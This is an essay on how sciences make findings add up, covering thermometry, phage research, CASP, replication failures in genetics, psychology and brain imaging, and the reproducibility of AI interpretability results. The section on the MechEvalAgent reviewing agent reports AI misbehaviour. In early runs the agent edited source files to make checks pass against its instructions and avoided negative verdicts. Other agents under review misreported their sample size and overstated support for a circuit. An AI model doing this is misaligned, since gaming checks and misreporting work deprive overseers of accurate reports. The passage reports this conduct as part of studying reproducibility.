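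However, thermometers all stuck at 20 would also agree with each other. Regnault had shown that air thermometers were consistent, but not that air expands evenly with temperature. His test could also have failed to single out one type, if several had passed but disagreed with one another, or if none had passed. And it covered only temperatures up to about 340°C. Josiah Wedgwood had proposed a scale for the much higher temperatures of furnaces, based on how much clay shrinks. Chang argues that the alternatives from Wedgwood's critics were each as poorly established as the clay scale, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another, as NYU notes.

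Regnault chose the air thermometer before he had a theory to justify it, but theory later gave the choice better support. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute scale of temperature that didn't depend on how any particular substance expands. According to the nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, James Joule and Thomson showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice.

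### Improving a standard by using it

Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and use what they find to correct the standard. The slides from NYU illustrate this with a problem of Fahrenheit's. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel's temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel needed to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find.

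Chang's solution is to guess, measure, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the fluids start at 0 and 100 degrees, the true answer is 40, and the vessel pulls the result a tenth of the way towards its own temperature:

measured temperature = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × vessel temperature

A vessel at 50 gives 41, a vessel at 41 gives 40.1, and a vessel at 40.1 gives 40.01. Each round removes nine tenths of the remaining error, although the experimenter does not know in advance that the right answer is 40.

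Sometimes iteration overturns the original standard. People first trusted devices in which a liquid rises and falls because the readings matched what they felt as warm and cold. But lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. The device gives a single reading for the same water, so scientists came to trust it over their hands. Iteration can also fail. In The HPS Podcast, Chang describes alchemy as a glorious dead end that produced wonderful things from an unproductive starting point.

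Like Laudan, Chang doesn't think truth is a usable measure of progress, since nobody has independent access to the true temperature. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that agreement between methods with different assumptions is evidence about the world. Jean Perrin used Brownian motion to estimate the number of particles in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the charge on oil drops, where Brownian motion interfered with the measurement. Isaac points out that both methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement could not independently confirm that assumption. But the agreement is good evidence for the number itself, which neither method assumed.

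Interpretability researchers can use Regnault's approach without first agreeing on what a correct feature is. They can train two SAEs that differ only in their random start and check whether both find the same features. This is harder than comparing two thermometers, which only takes subtracting one temperature from the other. Each SAE produces thousands of directions, and researchers must decide which ones to match and how close a match has to be. They must also decide which differences between SAEs shouldn't affect the features found. Dictionary size may be like the type of glass in a thermometer, which shouldn't change the reading, and in that case feature splitting is a failure. Or it may be more like the magnification of a microscope, and then researchers should expect different sizes to show different features.

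Isaac's point applies to interpretability too. If several methods all assume that features are directions, their agreement on the direction for French supports a claim about French but doesn't support the assumption that features are directions. Interpretability also has few equivalents of the steam point. The closest are artificial data and small networks in which researchers have planted the features, so they know what a method ought to find.

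### Seven viruses and one bacterium

Biologists who studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, needed shared materials as well as good instruments. In the early 1940s Max Delbrück and a circle of colleagues known as the phage group wanted to find out what genes are and how one phage particle produces about 200 within half an hour. But until 1944, according to the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so their results were almost impossible to compare.

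Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages called T1 to T7. All seven infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He also insisted on standard techniques.

The number of new particles a phage produces depends on the bacterial strain it infects. Subedi and Barr (2021), in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, found that T4 produces about 190 per infected cell in strain B but only 109 in K-12, another common laboratory strain. Before the treaty, two laboratories with these results could have disagreed about the virus when they had simply used different bacteria. Once both used strain B under the same conditions, a gap that large would have meant that one of them had made a mistake or found something new.

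Delbrück also trained people to use the shared system. In 1945 he organised the first of 26 annual phage courses at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State, and applicants to that course had to pass a mathematics test. Of some 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Many were probably interested already, so the courses don't fully explain their later careers. But the students learned the same methods on the same organisms, and attendance at the group's meetings grew from eight people in 1947 to hundreds.

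The shared material became more useful as researchers added to it. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar made a large collection of T4 mutants and gave them freely to other laboratories. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* names their work as one of two major studies that drew researchers to T4 from T2, until then the favourite. The treaty had limited the field to seven phages, but the mutants and other accumulated results helped determine which one researchers preferred.

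The treaty also had a drawback. The T phages generally kill the cells they infect, so biologists had to use other viruses to study lysogeny, in which a phage's genes stay dormant inside a bacterium and pass to its descendants. T1 was the least studied of the seven, and *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* suggests that this was because it survives drying and has a history of destroying laboratory cultures. Subedi and Barr, who had a set of sealed glass ampoules from 1972, chose not to open the one containing T1.

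Subedi and Barr opened the others to check whether a shared standard stays the same for decades. T3 and T7 were dead. The T4 from 1972 differed from one modern stock at 8 places in its genome and from another at 13, with no measurable effect on how it grew or which bacteria it could infect. But all three stocks differed from the reference genome in the public database at more than 170 places. The researchers concluded that the reference probably contained errors, which suggests that a community that shares its materials still has to check its records of them.

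### What a model organism needs

The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli have studied how larger communities formed around species such as the fruit fly, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*. They argue that making a model organism takes more than choosing a convenient species. Researchers also build stock centres that send out standard strains, databases that connect findings about the same gene, and norms about sharing material and data. A newcomer can then start from earlier findings and add results in a form that others can use.

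A few widely studied networks play a similar role in interpretability. InceptionV1 gave researchers a common set of neurons to examine, and many have worked on GPT-2 small, the language model in which researchers found the Mary-and-John circuit. Collections such as Gemma Scope resemble a stock centre, because a team can download an SAE instead of paying to train one. Copies of a network's weights also don't mutate. Interpretability researchers therefore have a better standard material than phage biologists had, although they have no agreement like the phage treaty and each team chooses its own models.

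But phage biologists could expect some of what they learned about genes to apply to other organisms, because living things share a common ancestry and largely the same genetic code. Nobody yet has an equally good reason to expect that a circuit in GPT-2 small exists in a much larger model. A small model may also lack the behaviour that matters most, as the T phages lacked lysogeny, the ability to lie dormant inside a host cell. Researchers can't use GPT-2 small to study how a model works through a long problem or recognises that someone is testing it. Companies also keep the weights of many of their strongest models private, so outside researchers can't make those models standard just by agreeing to.

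Shared material is also of limited use if researchers don't report how they studied it. Microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, raised this problem because the measurements depend on the sample, the design of the chip and the processing of the data. In 2001, a group of biologists published a reporting standard called MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), which specifies what a report must contain for others to interpret, reproduce and compare the experiment. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as the biological precedent for their guidelines.

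MIAME did not require anyone to agree on what genes do, so it is a promising model for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about features. An equivalent for activation patching could require researchers to report the prompts, the corruption method, the success measure and the components they tried without effect. The field has plenty of informal advice like this, but Lan and colleagues say it has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments. Even with such a standard, a researcher could fully report a badly designed experiment, and readers would still have to recognise that the design was bad.

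### Blind tests of protein structure

Predicting a protein's structure is a problem with a clear answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers wanted to compute it from the amino acid sequence. But a program could do well on proteins whose shapes its makers already knew and still fail on new ones.

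John Moult and other scientists started a contest in 1994 to remove this advantage. It is called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and takes place every two years:

1. Experimenters who have recently solved a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the sequence and hold back the structure.
2. The organisers release the sequence, and teams submit predictions by a deadline.
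3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure without knowing which team made which.
4. The teams meet to discuss the results and explain their methods.

The main score measures how many amino acids are close to their correct positions once the predicted and real structures are lined up. It averages the percentages of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of those positions. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Moult has said that a score of about 90 is informally considered comparable with experimental results.

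For about a decade up to 2016, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or below on the hardest proteins, for which no similar known structure could serve as a template. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones.

During the plateau, CASP kept researchers from mistaking a stream of new methods for progress, but it could not supply the missing ideas or data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since the 1970s. So the breakthrough depended on shared materials and new machine learning methods as well as a shared test.

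CASP resembles what the linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho call the common task method. Donoho lists three ingredients: a public set of training data, competitors who all attempt the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden data. Liberman traces the method to American research on speech recognition in the 1980s. Government funders had become wary of impressive claims they could not check, and an automatic score on hidden recordings let them see whether the programs were improving.

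Many benchmarks reuse the same questions for years, so researchers can gradually fit their methods to the test. CASP instead uses new proteins each time. Its scoring also partly addresses the worry that replacing benchmarks frequently, as Potts proposes, would make scores impossible to compare. CASP scores are only roughly comparable between years, since one year's proteins may be harder than another's, but a score of 90 always means that the prediction is close to a structure determined by experiment.

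Interpretability has no equivalent of that structure, because no laboratory can determine a language model's true circuits by another method. Researchers can plant a known algorithm in a network and ask others to find it, but a method that succeeds there may fail on a network that developed its own algorithms. Organisers could also remove some components from a model, keep the effects secret and ask teams to predict them from their explanations. Anyone could later check the measured effects by running the model. But two different explanations might predict the same effects, and a team might also do well with a statistical method that doesn't explain how the model works.

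Protein researchers have this last problem too. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape very well, but it doesn't show how the chain folds into that shape. A field can succeed at its common task and still leave an important scientific question open. This matters more for interpretability because its aim is explanation.

Everyone involved in CASP also agreed from the start that a protein structure is an arrangement of atoms in space, so the organisers could concentrate on how to score predictions. Interpretability has no comparable agreement. People who want better concepts before shared tests can reasonably cite CASP as support. Regnault's work is a good counterexample, because he had no agreed theory of temperature and still found a test that mercury thermometers failed.

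## Why findings failed to add up in genetics, psychology and brain imaging

Regnault found that mercury thermometers were unreliable by looking for disagreements between them. Researchers in genetics, psychology and brain imaging looked for disagreements only after they had published thousands of papers. Their failures show that findings need more than shared materials and contests to add up. Researchers also have to correct for the number of tests they run, try their methods where there is nothing to find, use the same measures, and have theories whose predictions could easily fail.

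### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in who becomes depressed. In the 1990s geneticists couldn't afford to search the whole genome for the genes responsible, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. One stretch of this gene has a short and a long version, which laboratories could easily tell apart.

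*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for articles on associations between genes and depression returned more than 1,500 results. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed. Pooling the published studies for 26 of the genes gave significant results for seven. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Chance alone should have produced only one or two significant results among 26 genes, so seven looked encouraging.

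Many early findings had failed to replicate, but researchers could explain this in two ways without giving up on the genes. First, a gene might matter only in certain circumstances. In the early 2000s Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the serotonin transporter gene. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Second, researchers might have chosen the right gene but tested the wrong variant of it. Both explanations were reasonable, but they gave researchers many more combinations to test. The thousands of studies that followed seemed to add up because they built on earlier results.

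The samples were far too small. A review of 103 studies of genes and circumstances from 2000 to 2009 found that the typical study had 345 participants. In a later search of the whole genome, the variant with the strongest evidence changed the odds of depression by only about 4%. Researchers would need roughly 34,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A significant result from such a study is therefore almost no evidence of whether the gene matters.

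Selective publication hid the problem. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. The replication attempts that found no effect also had larger samples than those that found one. Pooling published studies can't correct for this selection, because the unpublished results are still missing.

In 2019 a team checked the 18 genes that researchers had most often linked to depression, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. It registered its main analyses in advance. For the 16 genes where it could identify the most studied variant, the team tested that variant against several measures of depression. In more than 120 tests, one variant passed the team's lenient threshold, with a tiny effect on current symptoms. The team also ran more than 500 tests for combinations of a variant with a hardship such as childhood abuse,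 and none passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One of them, a dopamine receptor gene, was associated with depression in one large dataset but not in the other.

The earlier positive results for candidate genes were very probably false. Defenders of these genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to detect the genes' effects. But childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66% in the team's data, so the measures were good enough to pick up a known cause. The team also simulated data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Even then, it would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the earlier studies to have found.

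### Searching the whole genome

Geneticists had by then changed their approach. A genome-wide association study tests variants across the whole genome instead of a few chosen in advance. This removes the need to guess the right gene, but it makes the usual 5% standard useless. If a study tests a million variants and none has any effect, the expected number of false positives is:

1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000

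Geneticists therefore use a threshold of 5 in 100 million:

1,000,000 × 0.00000005 = 0.05

At this threshold, about one such search in 20 would produce a false positive. The threshold also makes a study miss most real effects unless its sample is enormous, so research groups had to pool their data. One study of depression combined data on 135,458 people with the condition and 344,901 without it.

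Only three of the 2019 team's 16 strongest results replicated in a separate British sample. But the team had calculated that between two and seven should, given how small the effects were and how many people were in the sample. Candidate-gene researchers had no such forecast, so they couldn't tell whether a failed replication was expected or worrying.

According to the 2026 review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, genome-wide studies have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. Geneticists can add to this list without starting again, which they couldn't do with candidate genes. The list doesn't explain how anyone becomes depressed, and it doesn't contain the handful of key genes that earlier researchers hoped to find. Some researchers still publish candidate-gene studies. The review covers studies of whether particular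 genes change the effect of exercise on depression. It's unlikely, according to the review, that any single common variant reliably does so.

The same arithmetic applies when interpretability researchers search a large dictionary of features for one that tracks a concept. Among 16,000 features unrelated to the concept, about 800 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

### Repeating a hundred psychology studies

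*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of psychology studies published in three leading journals in 2008. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered those plans before collecting data. They usually repeated the last experiment in an article because they thought the first was more often preliminary.

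Of the 100 original results, 97 were significant. The replications had enough participants that about 89 of the 97 should have been significant again if every effect had been real and as large as first reported. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, halved from 0.40 to 0.20.

The collaboration also judged success in other ways:

| What counts as a successful replication | Share |
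|---|---|
| The new result is significant and in the same direction | 36% |
| The team that repeated the study thinks it replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the new study's margin of error | 47% |
| The effect is significant when both studies are combined | 68% |

The last figure is generous, because it gives weight to the original results even if selective publication had inflated them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, and many teams each test it on 56 people, close to the typical size of the original studies. A team needs to observe a correlation of about 0.26 for statistical significance. Only about three in ten will do so, and the correlations they report will average about 0.35. If journals publish only those results, the published effect will be nearly twice the true one, even though every study was honest.

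The results fit this explanation. By the significance test, 63% of the original findings that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times replicated, compared with 18% of those that only just reached significance. The experience of the original or replication team made little difference. Effects in cognitive psychology replicated about 50% of the time and those in social psychology about 25%, partly because the original effects in social psychology were weaker.

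The project doesn't show that 64% of psychology findings are false, because the collaboration left out many expensive studies, repeated each result only once or twice, and may have changed something that affected the results. Many Labs, a separate series of projects in which many teams repeat the same few studies, got significant results for roughly 60% of the 51 effects in its first three rounds, according to *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*. The collaboration argued that if everything in a field replicated, its researchers would be taking too few risks.

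Psychologists responded with larger samples, preregistered plans and registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the result. These changes address chance and selective publication, but they do less to establish what a result means. The collaboration itself pointed out that a successful replication leaves this open. Any other explanation for the original finding would explain the replication equally well.

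### Theories that fade away

Long before these projects, the psychologist Paul Meehl complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that theories in social and clinical psychology were neither confirmed nor refuted. People got excited about a theory, applied it widely, ran into inconsistent results, made excuses for it and then lost interest. When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", meaning what people expect or demand of themselves. Psychologists hoped it would explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s some textbooks didn't mention it, although nobody had shown that the idea was wrong and Meehl thought it probably had some merit.

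His other example is the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer who read 196 papers on it from the 1960s concluded that they cast doubt on the claim they were supposed to explain. It was no longer clear that the experiments were about risk. After ten years of research, psychologists still didn't know whether groups outside the laboratory take more risks than individuals.

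Meehl accepted that people are hard to study. He listed 20 reasons, including the large number of genes that influence most traits, which candidate-gene researchers would later underestimate. But he also blamed the way psychologists tested their theories. A typical theory predicted only that two groups would differ, or that one would score higher than the other. Meehl thought that almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference. Even a theory with no truth in it will correctly predict which group scores higher about half the time.

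Better data therefore has the opposite effect in psychology from the one it has in physics (Meehl 1990). Suppose a theory implies that a quantity should be exactly 10. A measurement of 11 ± 2 is consistent with the theory, but a more precise measurement of 11 ± 0.1 refutes it. If the theory implies only that the quantity is above zero, the more precise measurement makes it look better supported, and so would almost any other positive number. Meehl wanted psychologists to predict numbers, even roughly, and check them by several methods. Failing that, they could predict a range, an order or the shape of a curve. He had in mind evidence like Perrin's and Millikan's estimates of the number of particles in a mole, which agreed even though the two methods could easily have given different numbers.

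Replication wouldn't have fixed the theories Meehl described. Psychologists could have successfully repeated every experiment on level of aspiration and still have shown only that people with different expectations behave differently. Interpretability could have the same problem. If an explanation predicts only that removing a component will make the model somewhat worse at a task, the prediction will often succeed even if the explanation is wrong. Predicting how much worse, and on which inputs, is a better test because a wrong explanation is more likely to fail it.

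Numerical predictions need measures that mean the same thing in different laboratories. If a psychologist uses a questionnaire that nobody else uses, the results may be repeatable, but nobody can combine them with results from other questionnaires until somebody works out how the scales are related. A shared name can hide this problem. Larry Hedges's *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987) mentions a review of sex differences in "spatial ability" that divided the term into spatial perception, mental rotation and spatial visualisation. A result about one of these may not hold for the others, and an average over all three might not describe any of them. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they use "feature" for several different things.

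### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers look for voxels whose activity changes with what a person is doing. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the photographs.

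The team had deliberately left out any correction for the number of tests. In a scan with 50,000 voxels and no real activity, a 5% threshold would mark about 2,500 of them as active. A simple correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to one in a million for each voxel.

The salmon study is also an example of a null comparison, a more general safeguard in which researchers run their whole procedure on something that can't have the property they are looking for. Any positive result must then come from the procedure, so a null comparison can expose errors that nobody thought of, while a statistical correction deals with one known source of error. The 2019 depression study did something similar when it compared candidate genes with other genes.

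*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies the lesson to neural networks, lists further problems that brain-imaging researchers discovered in the years around the salmon scan. Some standard statistical procedures gave too many false positives. Some researchers searched the brain for the voxels most closely correlated with a measure such as a personality score, then reported the correlation in only those voxels, which can be high even when the data are random. Others inferred a particular experience from activity in a brain region, although most regions are active during many different experiences. Correcting for multiple tests would not have caught this last mistake, because the activity was real.

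### Seventy teams and one dataset

By 2020 fMRI researchers had known about these problems for years, and a large project measured how much the choices they still had to make in analyzing data mattered. Seventy teams received scans of the same 108 people making decisions about risk, and each team had to answer the same nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether activity in a certain region was related to a certain feature of the task (described in Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet, 2025, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

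*Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data*, in The Scientist, reports that no two of the 70 teams analyzed the data in quite the same way, and that their conclusions varied. The participants, scanner and questions were the same for every team, so the disagreement had to come from the analysis. In an ordinary study, readers would have seen only one of the 70 answers, with no sign that another competent team might have reached the opposite one.

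A few ordinary decisions can produce many different analyses of the same data. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) analyzed brain scans of 1,080 people in 24 ways, using every combination of two software packages, two amounts of blurring, three ways of correcting for head movement and two models of how blood flow responds to brain activity. They called the root causes of the variation in results an open question and released the results so that others could study it.

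One response is to combine the analyses, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose four analyses each give a score of 1.5, where 1.96 counts as significant. If they came from four separate groups of people, the usual formula would divide the average score by its standard deviation, which is √(1/4) = 0.5:

1.5 / 0.5 = 3.0

This would be strong evidence. But four analyses of the same scans tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between each pair is 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is √0.85, or about 0.92:

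1.5 / 0.92 = 1.63

The combined result is no longer significant. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues developed several methods that make this kind of adjustment. All of them assume that every analysis is a suitable way to answer the question, so they can summarise the teams' results but can't identify a mistake that most teams share. Someone who applies three interpretability methods to the same activations should be equally careful about counting agreement between the methods as three pieces of evidence.

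Brain imaging researchers have therefore fixed some of their field's problems better than others. They can correct for the number of voxels tested with a line of code. No similar fix exists for the choice of analysis, but researchers can run several versions and report them all, which at least shows readers how much the results depend on that choice.

### Whether physics is really different

Meehl's complaint was well known by 1987, when Hedges tested whether "hard" sciences accumulate findings and "soft" sciences don't because experiments agree more in the hard sciences. He distinguished the accumulation of theories, in which later theories extend and unify earlier ones, from the narrower accumulation of results, in which repeated experiments agree. The first is hard to measure, but he could measure the second in both kinds of science.

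He used a statistic that physicists had relied on since the 1930s, the Birge ratio. It compares the disagreement between experiments with the errors that the experimenters themselves reported:

R = Σ (Tᵢ − T)² / Sᵢ², divided by (k − 1)

k is the number of experiments, Tᵢ is the result of one of them, Sᵢ is its reported error, and T is the average of all the results, weighted toward the more precise ones. If the experiments differ only by chance, R should be about 1. Three measurements of 10, 12 and 14, each with an error of 1, average 12 and give R = (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4, so they differ more than expected from their errors.

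Hedges compared 13 reviews of particle physics measurements with 13 reviews of research in psychology and education. The physics reviews covered the masses and lifetimes of particles such as the muon. The others covered topics such as school desegregation and the effect of teachers' expectations on children's IQ. The ratio of the observed variation among results to the variation expected from chance averaged 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in the social sciences. In each group, six of the 13 reviews showed significant disagreement.

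Physicists usually report more consistent results because they leave some studies out. The group that compiled the particle data had excluded 34% of the studies, sometimes because the data were poor or preliminary and sometimes because the result disagreed with the others. This lowered the average ratio to 1.43. Hedges lowered the social science ratio to 1.32 by removing about 4% of the studies. He also cites a standard 1961 handbook of metals that listed the thermal conductivity of 64 elements. By 1975, researchers knew that 25 of those values were wrong by more than 10%, and one by 245%.

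Hedges didn't choose his reviews at random, and he offered them as an illustration rather than proof. The ratio measures disagreement relative to the reported error, so physicists whose results differ in the sixth digit can get the same ratio as psychologists whose results range from a large effect to almost none. It also can't detect a bias that all the studies share. For example, if researchers publish only significant results, their studies may agree about an effect that doesn't exist.

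Still, his figures suggest that it is unreasonable to require every repeated measurement to agree before a field counts as cumulative, since particle physics would have failed that test. Physicists could tolerate the disagreements partly because they reported their errors as numbers, so anyone could see when two results conflicted, and because they were all trying to measure the same quantity, such as a particle's lifetime, which means the same thing in every laboratory.

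## Do interpretability results survive repetition?

Hedges could compare physics with psychology because researchers in both fields had measured the same things many times. Interpretability has no comparable set of repeated measurements, but several groups have re-examined its methods and results. What they found depends heavily on what they kept the same. Researchers can get three different results for one finding by rerunning the original code, training again from a new random start, and testing the claim on another team's model.

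### Rerunning the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduce MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by running it. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 written by AI agents and ten by people.

| Who did the research | Projects | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 10 | Repeated a published study, such as the one on the Mary-and-John circuit or modular addition |
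| AI agents | 10 | Investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm |
| People | 10 | Published research with its code |

MechEvalAgent worked through a checklist of yes-or-no items. Some concerned coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the recorded results. Others concerned reproducibility: whether the code ran, and whether a fresh session of the same AI model, given the plan and code but not the final report, could get numbers within 5% of the original ones. The rest covered whether the finding held for at least one example in a new model or on new data. The team ran every review three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any of the three reviews.

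More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The checks were very strict, so the larger number doesn't by itself indicate a replication crisis. A project could fail because a block of code unnecessarily repeated an earlier one, or because a line crashed, even if the next block fixed it. Overall, people's projects passed 78.9% of the checks, and the two groups of agent projects passed 75.0% and 75.7%.

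One AI agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the analysis on the whole dataset, as the written instructions specified. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. Another agent, repeating the Mary-and-John study, wrote that its results strongly supported the expected circuit. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent took the published conclusion from its training data. This failure is evidence against the agent's work, not against the original circuit.

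The human projects had more mundane problems. One paper on removing concepts from a model reported a probing analysis and a test against attacks, but the code for both was missing. Another project included a file that would not open because of a missing bracket. The groups differed most in statistics. Six of the ten human projects passed the check for error bars or another measure of uncertainty, but none of the 20 agent projects did.

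### Where the human reviewers disagreed

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported another 51, including the acronym agent's 20 examples, which the human reviewer had missed. In another project, the reviewer criticised an agent for switching to a different version of GPT-2 without giving a reason, but the code showed that it switched only when the first model failed to load.

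Human reviewers also caught errors. One noticed that an agent had reported a neuron's support for a hypothesis as +0.13, as though this were an average over the whole task, when the figure came from the translation part alone. Human reviewers and MechEvalAgent disagreed most about repetitive code, where they gave the same verdict only 30–40% of the time. They also disagreed about generalisation. MechEvalAgent sometimes required only that the early layers of a new model seem to do roughly the same job, which the human reviewers thought was far too shallow a test.

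Overall agreement was above 80%, but most items passed, so a reviewer who approved everything would also have agreed with the human raters most of the time. The raters had also designed the system they were judging, and they rated only one of its three runs. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and it tended to avoid negative verdicts. The team restricted its access to files and had a separate agent verify the replications.

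Still, reviewers have good reason to run the code. When the team let the reviewing agent read the work but not run it, its agreement with people fell to about 45%. The checks are also quick. People needed 2.2 hours per project on average and more than three for the human-written ones, while MechEvalAgent took about an hour for those and usually under half an hour for the rest. A journal or conference could run these checks on every submission, as long as nobody took a pass as evidence that the finding was true.

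### A new random start

A pass proves little because a computer running the same script on the same inputs usually produces the same result. Suppose a script trains an SAE from random seed 1 and one of the resulting features responds to French legal terms. Anyone who runs the script with the same seed should get that feature again, but a thousand successful reruns would still be a single sample. Similarly, a psychologist who puts the same questionnaires through the same software a thousand times has still only questioned one group of people. To learn whether the feature depends on the network or on chance, researchers have to train SAEs from different seeds.

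In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In one large setting, the SAEs shared about 30% of their features. This figure is rough because it depends on how close a match has to be, but even a generous reading suggests that an SAE doesn't produce a fixed inventory of what a network represents. If a paper describes ten typical features from one SAE, we should expect perhaps three of them to appear in another trained with a different seed.

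The other seven may still be real. The network may represent far more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run could pick out a different selection of them. Or the unshared items may be arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations. The overlap between two runs can't distinguish these possibilities. Training many more SAEs would help, because real features should keep reappearing, while arbitrary ones should mostly continue to be new.

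Song and colleagues replied in 2025 that researchers can make SAEs considerably more consistent by choosing their design and training more carefully, and that the field should treat consistency as a goal. On this view, the 30% figure describes a particular setup, not SAEs in general. This seems right, and it is the sort of improvement Regnault made when he moved from mercury to air thermometers. It also has the same limitation, because a training method could return the same dictionary every time for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

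### Changed prompts and settings

Circuits have their own version of the problem. Patching every connection in a large model one at a time is slow, so researchers often use an approximation called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

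If an activation is 5 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 1, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × 1 = 3. The estimate is exact only if the output changes along a straight line between the two values. A refinement called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient at several points between them. Software then ranks all the connections by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

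This method could be unstable because a connection that scores just above the cut-off on one set of prompts may fall just below it on another. The resulting diagrams would then differ even though the model had not changed. Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined the variance of EAP-IG in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work, among other evidence, when it warns that circuits vary with minor experimental choices.

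How much this matters depends on which connections change. If the strongest ones appear every time and only the marginal ones come and go, the main claim of a circuit paper may well hold. Readers can't tell from a single diagram which case it is. Researchers could repeat the search on 100 random samples of prompts and report, for example, that one connection appeared 98 times and another 40 times. Later researchers would then know which to build on.

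### Networks that have learned nothing

A method can also give the same answer every time because it would give that answer for any network. Researchers can check for this with a null comparison, which is unusually easy to set up in this field. They take the same architecture, give it random weights and rerun the whole analysis.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

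- the ordinary trained model;
- models with random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones, either with or without the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input and output);
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time.

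The team then scored how interpretable the features were, using a sample of 100 from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read examples of text that activated it and wrote a label. Given only the label, a language model then judged whether the words highlighted in new examples were really the ones that activated the feature. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

The control scored close to chance, as it should. But in many settings the models with random weights scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly at the largest size. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. A researcher could not have told the trained models from the random ones by these averages alone.

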